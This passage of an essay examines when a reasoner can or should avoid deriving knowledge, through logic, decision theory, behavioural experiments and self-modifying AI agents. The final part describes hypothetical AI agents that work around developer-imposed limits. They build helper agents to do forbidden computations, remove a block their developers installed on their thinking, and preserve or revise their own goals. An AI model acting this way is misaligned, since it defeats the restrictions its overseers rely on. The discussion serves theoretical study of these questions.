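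However, people who believed the hypothesis would have been right to be confident that this discovery wouldn't help anyone solve a real 3-SAT problem. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a problem that large.

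The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps, and decades of research had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. Many researchers expected it to fall to 2, the lowest possible value, since the answer has n² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a faster method in October, which outside researchers have since re-proved, and in November released a computer-checked proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Faster methods did exist, as the researchers expected, but they cannot bring the exponent down to 2.

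Two successes out of four don't give a general success rate, because these are famous problems, not a random sample. Nor do they show that mathematicians are worse at judging what algorithms can't do, since the belief that VP and VNP differ was a judgment of that kind and was correct. People's failure to find an algorithm may reflect only their own limits, so a near-omniscient reasoner's failure to find an algorithm or a proof would be better evidence. A reasoner that had deliberately not looked would lack this evidence and have to rely on analogies and other people's failures.

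People can also be right about a theorem without knowing when someone will prove it. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

### Knowing that and knowing how

In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He thought knowing how was an ability, such as the ability to ride a bicycle. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of factual knowledge, because knowing how to do something means knowing of a particular way that it is a way to do it.

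Their account suits the safe well. Anyone who can turn a dial and knows that the code is 63 knows how to open it. Everyone who has seen the safe knows that *some* code opens it, but this hardly helps them unless they know which one does.

A person can prove that he knows a secret without revealing it. Suppose a man claims to know the code to a safe. The owner locks a note inside and turns her back. If he then brings her the note, she has good reason to believe him. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced a mathematical version of this idea, the zero-knowledge proof. It convinces someone that a statement is true without giving her anything else that she couldn't have worked out herself.

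In a standard example, someone claims to have colored a map with three colors so that no two neighboring regions match. He wants to convince a skeptic without showing her the coloring.

1. He randomly swaps the three colors, for example by turning red to blue, blue to green and green to red, and covers every region.
2. She chooses a border between two regions.
3. He uncovers those two regions, and she checks that their colors differ.
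4. They start again with a new random swap.

If no valid coloring exists, at least one border must have matching colors on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, a cheat therefore has at most a 99% chance of passing each round, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing a thousand rounds. An honest person always passes. In each round the skeptic sees only two different colors chosen at random, which she could have produced herself, so she learns that a coloring exists but gets no help in finding it.

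A method like this would let a reasoner believe that a problem has a solution without learning the solution. The method gives away no information about the solution, but a reasoner that can quickly color the map can still do so, since the map itself determines which colorings are valid. The usual digital version also replaces the covers with encryption, which a capable enough reasoner might break.

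Less formal announcements can have a similar effect. Aaronson recalls that Hardy, on a ship he feared might sink, sent colleagues a telegram claiming to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, so that if he drowned, people might think the proof had been lost with him. They would have had only his word for it. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved it in November 2026, the evidence was much better, because the proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the result the next day, after dozens of the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

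Anyone can now be confident of the Riemann Hypothesis without having followed its derivation. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost fourteen years to read at 50 pages a day. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that as of October, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately, also had a Lean certificate, but that apparently nobody yet understood it.

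De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and give people understanding. Mathematicians do want to know why the hypothesis is true, and Aaronson thinks it may take them years to extract the ideas. That gives them a reason to want more than the certificate, but no reason to doubt the theorem. A person who had promised only not to derive the Riemann hypothesis could read the announcement and keep her promise, though she would have broken a promise not to know whether the hypothesis was true.

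### An attack described only by its existence

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them to the US government. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, their methods, or the exact dates of the discoveries.

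Many readers would already have thought such weaknesses were possible. In September, Pimpale (2026) had warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. The announcement made anyone who trusted the two companies nearly certain that such weaknesses existed, without giving them a derivation.

It also helped would-be attackers. Two groups had succeeded separately, which suggests that a third could too. The weaknesses were in the mathematics, so an attacker would know not to look only for programming errors. The companies also ruled out the US standards agency NIST's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and this left fewer places to search. Attackers could rely on the companies' confirmation that the weaknesses existed, whereas Soviet physicists had to infer a secret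 program from missing publications.

But defenders needed much of the same information. They could protect themselves by moving to the post-quantum standards, but they had to know that those standards were unaffected. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own moves forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Others could make the same decision without the statement explaining the attack.

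The companies could have gone further and demonstrated an attack without publishing it, at least if it was strong enough. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had detailed attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of the cipher AES, noting that neither attack affected systems in use. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack is very easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages of their choice. An attacker could keep the code secret and give a similar demonstration by signing messages that a skeptic chose. A small speedup to an attack is harder to demonstrate this way, and may need a formal proof and an expert to check that it proves the right statement.

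The day before the companies' statement, Goldwasser argued that testing cryptography strengthens it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). The companies cited her view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, withholding a method gives people time to replace the vulnerable systems, but others may still derive the method.

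### What an underived belief already supplies

Not deriving a conclusion is least effective at keeping a reasoner from forbidden knowledge when that knowledge is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A good reasoner may already be 95% confident of the answer without deriving it, and that is enough for many decisions. For example, someone deciding whether to replace an encryption system doesn't need proof that it is weak. To stay ignorant, a person would have to avoid indirect evidence and other people's announcements as well as the proof.

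It protects much more when the forbidden knowledge is a particular code, key or method. The protection depends on how many candidates remain and how easily someone can test them. A person with only the sum clue has a credence of 0.1 in 63, but if the safe allows unlimited attempts, she can try all ten codes and will need 5.5 attempts on average. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so knowing that one of them is correct is of no practical use.

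When the forbidden knowledge is a proof, a reasoner that confidently believes the theorem can still use it as a premise and derive its consequences. But without the ideas behind the proof, it can't adapt the proof's methods to other problems, and preventing that may be the main reason for keeping the proof secret.

These protections weaken as the reasoner becomes more capable. A person who learns that an attack exists may still need years of work to find it, and may reasonably decide not to start. A near-omniscient reasoner could find many such attacks quickly once it thought the search worthwhile, so learning that one exists might be nearly all it needs to find it.

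## When it is rational to choose not to know

If a capable reasoner can find almost anything it searches for, its ignorance depends on what it has reason not to search for. Decision theory offers few such reasons. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal agent deciding alone never lowers her expected utility by gathering free information before she chooses. Expected utility is the average value of an option's outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Torsell (2024) notes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and that a 1931 paper by Hosiasson was another forerunner.

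### What free information is worth

Suppose someone who has heard only the sum clue can take a payment of 5 or bet on the code. The bet pays 12 if the code is above fifty and nothing otherwise. Five of her ten candidates are above fifty, so the bet is worth 6 on average and she should take it. If she can first find out whether the code is above fifty, she will bet when it is and take the payment when it isn't, which is worth 8.5 on average.

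| What she does | Code above fifty | Code not above fifty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the payment | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Takes the bet | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Finds out, then chooses | 12 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Finds out, with a 10% risk of losing 40 | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |

The general proof makes the same comparison. Write Cr for her credences, h for a way the world might be, p for a possible finding, and u(a, h) for the value of option a if h is true. Then

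Σₚ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h and p) u(a, h) ≥ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h) u(a, h).

On the left she picks the best option for each finding, and on the right she picks one option for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because she could pick the same option whatever she found. Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxes in *Don't Look Now*. If each American state has the tax regime that gives its residents the highest total income, the country's total will be at least as high as under any single national regime.

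In the last row of the table, the knowledge has a 10% chance of leading to a loss of 40, which is an average loss of 4. Without that risk, the knowledge was worth 2.5 to her, so finding out is now worth 1.5 less than betting in ignorance. She should avoid finding out whenever the chance of the loss is above 6.25%. The example doesn't contradict Good, because the information is no longer free. According to Wheeler, Bayesians usually reply to supposed exceptions by saying that they involve a hidden cost, which the agent can weigh against the benefit. That seems right here, but she has to recognize the cost before she learns anything.

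### Where the costs come from

Other people may react to what she knows. Suppose the man offering the bet sees her find out whether the code is above fifty. He realizes that she will now bet only if she will win, so he withdraws the offer. She is left with the payment of 5, which is less than the bet was worth to her when she knew nothing. He would have kept the offer open if he could see that she didn't know. But leaving two clues uncombined might not protect her, because if he knew that she had both and could do algebra, he would probably withdraw the bet whether or not she had worked out the code.

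A reasoner may also misuse what she learns. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that Good's proof assumes she is certain to update her beliefs correctly and then choose the best option. He imagines a prisoner who would do better not to run an experiment, because she expects a worm in her brain to make her believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows.

A more ordinary reason to choose not to know is a lack of self-control. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study a person who can learn for free how much a pleasure will harm her later, but who gives the present extra weight and can't bind her future self. Suppose a cigarette gives her pleasure worth 4 today and causes later harm worth either 5 or 15, with equal chances. She faces the same choice every day, indefinitely, and counts everything after today at half its value.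 If she doesn't know which harm she faces, the average of 10 counts as 5, so she doesn't smoke. If she learns that the harm is only 5, it counts as 2.5 and she smokes.

Today's cigarette would then seem worth 1.5 to her. But she would also smoke on later days, and from today's point of view each of those cigarettes is a loss of 0.5, because she halves both its pleasure and its harm. With more than three of them ahead, she does better not to find out. Tomorrow she will face the same calculation, so her ignorance can last even though she never commits herself to it. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that in their model, every equilibrium with this kind of ignorance is better for all of the person's successive selves than the one in which she learns everything. (An agent that could rewrite its own preferences might remove the bias instead.)

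Ignorance can also help people indulge. In an experiment with restaurant-style meals, *Strategic self-ignorance* reports that 58% of participants ignored free information about calories, and that those at risk ate significantly more as a result. They may have avoided the information because it would have changed what they did next. The smoker should avoid hers for the same reason, but here the change would have been for the better.

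Knowledge may also leak. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) uses that term for risks that arise when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it. The forum post *types of information hazards* summarizes several of his categories. A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is a data hazard. A general idea can be dangerous without such details, such as the news that someone has found a weakness in widely used cryptography. An attention hazard arises when merely drawing attention to something increases the risk, even if people already "know" it. This last category fits conclusions that follow from public facts, since pointing out that two published clues belong together may do harm without revealing anything new.

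How much not deriving a conclusion protects her depends on what is likely to leak and how hard the conclusion is to derive from it. Leaving the code underived does little if a thief could steal her notes, because they contain both clues and he could derive the code in three lines of algebra. It would protect her much more if the derivation would take experts a year.

Some exceptions to Good's theorem are harder to explain as hidden drawbacks. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if she expected you to take that box and leave an open box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theory judges an option by how good it would be to learn that you had chosen it, so it favors taking only the closed box. Skyrms observes that a follower of this theory would refuse a free look inside the closed box, because they would then take both boxes whatever they saw, and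 taking both would be evidence that the closed box was empty. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds in causal decision theory, which judges options by their effects, so this exception depends on a disputed theory of choice.

Ahmed and Salow's exception depends on a disputed account of evidence. In their example, a clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a glance tells you the position only to within one place on either side. For 60 cents each, you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd or one that pays $1 if it is even. If the hand is at 53, your evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54, so you become two-thirds confident that the position is even and buy the losing bet. You would buy the losing bet at every other position too, so it is rational not to look. The argument works only if you can't tell exactly what your evidence is. Otherwise you could infer that the hand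 was at the middle of the three positions.

### Whether the theorem covers thinking

The usual form of Good's theorem assumes a logically omniscient agent, so it gives no reason to think anything through. The holder of both clues needs no more facts about the safe, but she can still gain from reasoning.

Good used the term "dynamic probability" for credences that change through thought alone. Skyrms shows that the theorem extends to them if the agent trusts the process that will change her mind. In symbols, the condition is

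Cr(q, given that her later credences are Cr*) = Cr*(q).

For example, if she learned that thinking would leave her 90% confident of something, she would become 90% confident of it now. So her present credence is the average of the credences she might end up with.

Suppose she has both clues but has so far used only the sum clue, and someone offers her the same bet. If her credence that the code is above fifty is c, the better option is worth the larger of 5 and 12c. Her credence is now 0.5, so that option is worth 6. If she expects thinking to settle the matter, and either answer seems equally likely, thinking first is worth 8.5, the same as finding out was before. Even a partial line of thought would be useful. If it moved c to either 0.8 or 0.2, thinking first would be worth the average of 9.6 and 5, which is 7.3. But as Skyrms writes, "If you know where you're going, you're already there,"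 so she must be uncertain of the result for thinking to have this value.

Ulysses expected the sirens' song to make him stop believing that the rocks were dangerous, even though they would still be dangerous. He was therefore right to prevent himself from hearing the song or acting on it. Similarly, a person might refuse to follow an argument that she expects to mislead her. This is no reason to avoid working out the code, because the algebra is reliable. More generally, the risk of being misled becomes a weaker reason not to follow an argument as a reasoner gets better at spotting mistakes.

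The condition also requires sensible credences about what thinking will reveal. These are easy to assign for ten possible codes but much harder for mathematics as a whole. *Embedded Agency* (2019) expresses doubt that the Bayesian approach works well there without restricting the subject.

Thinking also takes time that a limited mind could use for other things. Skyrms notes that someone who always accepted one more free piece of information before deciding might never act. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) proves that an agent with limited memory may do best to ignore some possibilities so that it can learn more about the others, but these cases disappear as memory grows. Skyrms also finds that the theorem still favors learning for an agent that could have infinitely many learning experiences in a finite time and then decide. A near-omniscient reasoner therefore has few reasons based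 on effort to avoid drawing a conclusion, and would need to expect some harm from the conclusion itself, such as breaking a promise.

A reasoner could often get most of the benefit without the harm by answering a less specific question. The bet depends only on whether the code is above fifty, and she can work that out from the sum of the digits and the fact that the first digit is larger. If the risk of losing 40 comes only from knowing the exact code, answering this less specific question is worth the full 8.5. Knowing that the code is 63 would add nothing unless another decision depended on it, such as whether to open the safe.

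### People who prefer not to know

People have reasons for ignorance that Good's theorem leaves out. Hertwig and Engel identify several functions of deliberate ignorance, including avoiding distress or regret, preserving suspense, improving performance and gaining a strategic advantage, sometimes over oneself. Liza's refusal to take the Huntington's test is an example of avoiding distress, and Feynman's refusal to see the key to his coded letters is an example of preserving suspense. Brown and Walasek, in *Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice*, describe an economic model in which a patient weighs the pain of bad news against the better treatment it would allow. They also give examples of ignorance that improves performance, such as ignoring information that would trigger a known bias. A stronger reasoner would have less need to guard against bias this way, but greater ability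 wouldn't by itself make bad news less painful.

Ignorance can also serve as an excuse. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann 2013) describes a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang. In the basic version, players chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each, and 74% chose $5 each. In another version, there was an even chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, so that taking the $6 also gave the stranger $5. Players could click a button to find out, at no cost.

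Forty-four percent of players didn't click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among players who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, only 25% took the $6. A purely selfish player would have no use for the information, but only 26% of players took the $6 in the basic version, fewer than the 44% who didn't click. So some of those who didn't click would probably have been generous if they had known that it would help the stranger.

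Spiekermann concludes that caring only about how much each person received can't explain the result, because someone with those preferences would have had nothing to lose by clicking. He and Weiss suggest that some players think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are sure it will help. Those players have a reason to avoid the information, since it could oblige them to give up a dollar. Other researchers emphasize self-image. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews evidence that people avoid information to protect a flattering view of themselves.

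*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the main finding in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, and found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could remain ignorant than when they received the information automatically. According to Medical Xpress (2023), people who chose to learn the consequences were 7 points more likely to be generous than people who were simply told. This fits the idea that people who want an excuse to be selfish stay ignorant, so those who look are more generous on average.

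The rate of ignorance varies widely, however. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found rates from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%, in 14 studies that used versions of the same game. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when players had to choose it instead of getting it by default. Grossman and Hua think inattention may account for a sizable share of the ignorance, which would make it less deliberate than it looks. They also mention that some people avoided the information in case it gave them a reason not to be generous, but this was rare and often disappeared after small changes to the experiment.

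Most of this research concerns people who, like the player who doesn't click, could have looked up a fact and didn't. The holder of both clues already has the facts and lacks only the inference. Exley and Kessler (2024), in *Motivated Errors*, come closer to her situation. In three sets of experiments with thousands of people, they found that participants made mistakes that gave them an excuse for behaving as they wanted. Some were mistakes of reasoning, such as correlation neglect, treating pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister reproduced all the reported results from the original data and code, although they found the code poorly documented.

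People may reason less carefully when a correct conclusion would be inconvenient. But we can't tell from a person's choice alone whether she failed to draw the conclusion or drew it and acted as if she hadn't. Brown and Walasek note that models of deliberate ignorance will eventually have to explain how people's incomplete and contradictory knowledge relates to their reasoning.

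## Whether a self-modifying agent would keep its own blind spot

The smoker does better not to learn how much cigarettes will harm her because she is biased toward the present. If she could remove that bias, she would have no use for her ignorance. People can't rewrite themselves so freely, but a computer program with access to its own code might be able to. If such an agent has a blind spot, meaning a lasting, self-imposed gap in what it infers, it can reconsider that gap whenever it improves itself or builds a successor. The blind spot will therefore last only if the agent still prefers to have it.

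### Tolerating a trait and insisting on it

The Alignment Forum's entry on *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when changing its own code or building a successor, it would only create an agent that thinks similarly in that respect. Reflective consistency is weaker, because it requires only that the agent would approve of a successor like itself. The entry's example is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected results are good enough. It would approve of another satisficer, but its first redesign could still produce a maximizer, which always chooses the best plan, because a maximizer's results would also be good enough.

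Suppose an agent has both clues to the safe but hasn't worked out the code because it has no use for it. It would be content with a successor that didn't work out the code either, but equally content with one that derived everything it could. Its ignorance is therefore reflectively consistent but not stable. It would be stable only if the agent had a reason to reject successors that know the code.

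### Why an agent might remove the gap

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would develop similar "drives", whatever its goal. Better algorithms improve everything an agent does afterwards, so it has a strong motive to improve them. Competitors push people and companies toward rational behavior by exploiting their mistakes, but they can exploit only the mistakes that somebody has already found. Omohundro expects a self-improving agent to look for all its weaknesses, including those nobody has exploited yet, and to remove them unless they would take too many resources to fix.

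A blind spot can look like one of these weaknesses, because traders can keep making money from an agent that prices a provable conclusion as if it were in doubt. Whether the agent would then derive the conclusion depends on whether accurate beliefs serve its goals and whether it can find and close the gap without giving up too much. Good's theorem supports the idea that accurate beliefs help, but only if getting the information has no drawbacks, and an agent usually adopts a blind spot because it expects the knowledge to do some harm. In that case keeping the gap is not a mistake, and the agent could refuse such bets. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes drives as tendencies that an agent acts on "unless something explicitly contradicts them", and a serious enough harm could count as such a contradiction.

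Omohundro is probably right that a capable agent could overcome its blind spot if it wanted to. Its designers might bar it from its own code, or make it feel something like nausea at the thought of changing the code. An agent with a good reason to change would treat either as a problem to solve. It might build a second agent to do the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software and change only that. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on self-modifying agents, would prefer to assume that one level of the learning algorithm stays fixed, which might make it easier to argue that the AI will have certain desirable properties. A blind spot at that level wouldn't need the agent's approval, but it would last only until the agent had both a motive and a means to get around it.

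### How an agent could find its own gap

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, considers an AI that doesn't model some part of reality and doesn't want to. This is difficult because most facts are linked to many others. An AI that tried to predict everything except the contents of your basement might develop something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose, because this would make its other predictions more accurate. A mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime might have to ignore the fact that its digits add up to nine. She would also have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111, or fail to notice the result. Yudkowsky adds that an imperfect exclusion might be good enough in practice.

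These links could also lead an agent to notice a gap it doesn't remember creating. If it checked its predictions, it might find that it did worse on one subject than it would expect from its general ability. It would then have to guess where the gap came from.

The forum post *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes a hypothetical AI whose developers block it from thinking about distant superintelligences, fearing that they could manipulate it if it did. After reading a science-fiction story, the AI notices a strange obstacle whenever it tries to think about such beings in relation to its own values. It can see that its developers probably installed the block to protect it. But a hostile intelligence could have installed the same block to hide its own interference, so the AI removes the block to find out. The post concludes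 that such exclusions are probably "metastable", which suggests that they last until something disturbs them strongly enough.

The post acknowledges that this is a single invented story, and the story depends on the AI not knowing who installed the block. An agent that chose its own blind spot could record the reason, as a person who promised not to combine two clues might leave herself a handwritten note. If the record were hard to forge, it would remove the suspicion that someone else had installed the block. But a later, more capable version of the agent could read the reason and disagree with it.

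### When the reason runs out

Suppose an agent loses 2 units of value a year through worse decisions if it leaves a conclusion underived. If it derives the conclusion, it faces a 1% chance each year of losing 1,000 units, perhaps because a thief might copy its memory. That risk amounts to an average loss of 10 units a year, so the agent should stay ignorant and build successors that do the same. If better security cuts the risk below 0.2%, the average loss falls below 2 units a year, and the agent should derive the conclusion. A risk that started at 1% and halved every five years would reach 0.2% during the twelfth year.

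Self-improvement can change both what an agent loses by not knowing the conclusion and what it risks by knowing it. A more capable agent could do more with the conclusion, so it would lose more by staying ignorant. It could probably protect its memory better, but it might also attract more capable thieves. Anyone who relies on a blind spot of this kind therefore has to expect the agent to repeat the comparison, possibly with a different result.

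One reason to keep the blind spot a little longer is that the agent can always derive the conclusion later but may not be able to forget it. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.3% or 0.05%, and the agent will find out which in a year. The agent would lose an average of 1.75 a year if it knew the conclusion and 2 a year if it didn't, so deriving it now seems better. But if the agent waits until it learns the risk, it can stay ignorant and lose 2 a year if the risk is high, or derive the conclusion and lose 0.5 a year if the risk is low, for an average loss of 1.25. Compared with deriving the conclusion now, waiting loses an extra 0.25 in the first year and saves an average of 0.5 in each year after that.

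### Valuing ignorance for its own sake

If an agent values not knowing for its own sake, its blind spot doesn't depend on these estimates. Omohundro argues that agents will usually protect their utility functions, which rank outcomes by how much the agent wants them, because an agent that switched to a different function would do worse by its current one. An agent that values not knowing the code will expect a successor without that goal to be more likely to learn the code, so it will prefer a successor that shares the goal.

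*Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses its title phrase for cases in which agents with different traits each want to keep their own. If a preference for ignorance is such a trait, greater ability won't remove it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an extreme case, an AI whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible.

This is consistent with Omohundro's claim that an agent would work around its own nausea, because the nausea gets in the way of the agent's goals, whereas a final goal is part of what the agent is trying to achieve. But the agent will pursue only the goal it actually has. If it wants only not to derive the code itself, it could build another machine to derive the code and open the safe, just as a person could technically keep her promise by giving both clues to a locksmith. To prevent this, the goal would have to cover successors, tools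 and anyone else who acts for the agent.

An agent can also preserve its goal of staying ignorant and still give up the ignorance. Suppose it values not knowing the safe's code at 5 a year, and knowing the code would bring it 8 a year in other ways. It will work out the code, but it will still want its successors to value ignorance at 5, because they will then make the same trade-offs it would. The blind spot would survive in all circumstances only if the agent valued ignorance more than everything the code could bring, and such an agent would not work out the code even to free a child locked in the safe.

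Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with an exception to the rule that agents protect their goals. In a conflict, an agent might gain by giving itself a desire to retaliate, even at its own expense, and letting its opponents know. An agent might similarly give itself an aversion to learning a secret so that others would trust it near the secret, and the aversion could outlast the reason for adopting it.

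### Judging knowledge without having it

An agent deciding whether to keep its blind spot has to estimate the value of knowledge it refuses to have. *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* argues that nobody can rationally choose to be biased, because you can't know the consequences of a bias until you have got rid of it, and by then it is too late to go back. A driver who overestimates her skill may worry less and not wear a seat belt. To decide whether her peace of mind is worth the danger, she would have to know how well she really drives.

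The person with the two clues is in a better position, because she has no false belief to distort her estimate. In the earlier bet, she could work out that knowing whether the code was above fifty was worth 2.5 without knowing the answer, because she could list the possible answers and say what each would be worth. An agent that refuses to think about a whole subject can't do this. It can only estimate what such conclusions are worth on average, judging by similar ones it has already drawn.

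These estimates are unreliable if a few conclusions account for most of the value. Suppose a closed subject contains 1,000 conclusions. One is worth 5,000 and the rest are worth 1 each, so the average is about 6. The agent looks at 100 conclusions from a similar subject with the same mix of values. There is about a 90% chance that all 100 are worth 1, in which case the agent will estimate the average at 1. If it expects each conclusion to do harm worth 3, it will keep the subject closed, even though opening it would bring twice as much benefit as harm. If the rare conclusion were disastrous instead of valuable, the agent could make the opposite mistake and open a subject it should have kept closed.

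Someone else could examine what is in the agent's blind spot and tell the agent only whether the blind spot was still worth keeping, much as the censors at Los Alamos held the cipher keys that Feynman didn't want to see. But if they said it was no longer worth keeping, the agent would learn something important about what was in it.

### Trusting a successor

An agent also has to judge its successors without knowing everything they will do. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent's earlier stages trust its later stages, so that the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

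In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that take an action only if they can prove it meets some standard. Ideally, such an agent could prove in advance that whatever its successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. The agent therefore can't prove in advance that everything proved by a successor that reasons exactly as it does will be true.

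This obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues sketch several theorems about them. The simplest assumes that the results of a policy depend only on the agent's outward behavior. The agent then never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, since it could get the same results by behaving as the rewritten version would. But it might be indifferent, so this is closer to reflective consistency than to stability.

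The assumption also excludes some of the best reasons for having a blind spot. If a thief can read an agent's memory, an agent that knows the code but acts as if it doesn't is in more danger than one that doesn't know it. Where the assumption holds, the agent would gain nothing by staying ignorant, because it could learn the code and act as if it hadn't. These theorems therefore give little support to the idea that a blind spot would survive.

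Demski and colleagues also prove a result for an agent that makes decisions one at a time and doesn't know in advance what it will choose. The result requires that each change the agent makes to itself can affect only one of its responses. The agent must also be able to tell how good its best later action will be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned follow-up, argues that errors in these estimates don't grow as they pass through the proof and average out as the agent learns. One version of the argument requires the agent to explore its environment, which could conflict with leaving part of that environment unexamined.

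### Keeping to a policy chosen before learning

These theorems concern updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned about its situation. In the standard example, someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks you for $10. If it lands tails, she gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. An updateless agent pays, even though paying after seeing heads just loses $10, because before the toss a policy of paying is worth $45 on average.

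An updateless agent could keep a blind spot after the benefit had passed. Suppose a partner offers an agent 30 now for a promise never to derive a certain conclusion, and the agent will lose 2 a year for ten years by not knowing it, so the deal is worth 10 overall. Once an ordinary agent had the payment, it would gain by breaking the promise, so a partner who could predict this would not pay. An updateless agent would keep the promise, so it could get the 30.

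In the comments on the 2024 forum post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that updateless agents refuse to learn. He argued that they can take in new information and respond as their earlier selves would have wanted, so they should never need to stay ignorant unless someone else punishes them for knowing. The post's author agreed, but replied that an agent must still decide in advance which actions may depend on which information, and that agents with different initial beliefs will decide differently. An agent that has promised only not to use the code can therefore keep its promise without a blind spot, but an agent whose partner paid it to stay ignorant of the code needs one.

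Another commenter proposed that agents should be updateless about what they observe but not about what they calculate, so that they would never have a strategic reason to avoid thinking clearly. The author objected that other agents might not accept the same restriction and might exploit those that did.

### Committing too early

An agent that commits itself before learning may choose badly because it knows so little. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that agents that care only about consequences may commit too soon, with disastrous results. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can force the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly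 different ideas of what counts as bullying, which leads to war when they meet years later.

The same pressure could lead an agent to adopt a blind spot too hastily. An agent playing chicken has a reason to swerve if it works out that its opponent won't. It might therefore decide not to think about its opponent at all, without first understanding what else it would miss.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a case in which early ignorance is useful. The United States and China might agree to share some future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. Once one side knew it would win, it would have less reason to agree. This is a reason to make some agreements early, but the two countries can keep learning after they agree, which an agent with a permanent blind spot can't do.

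Demski and colleagues face a related difficulty. An updateless agent relies on its initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They would like the agent to use what it works out later whenever that would help. In their version of the coin example, you don't know how biased the coin is, but you see some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what you would do after the tosses you actually saw, you should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay if it is below 10/11. If she averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the ones you saw and pay.

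They don't yet know how to extend this to calculations, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. They conjecture that some further conditions on the agent's beliefs would be enough for a more realistic theorem. Even that theorem might not cover blind spots, because it would have to allow for outcomes that depend on what an agent knows as well as what it does.

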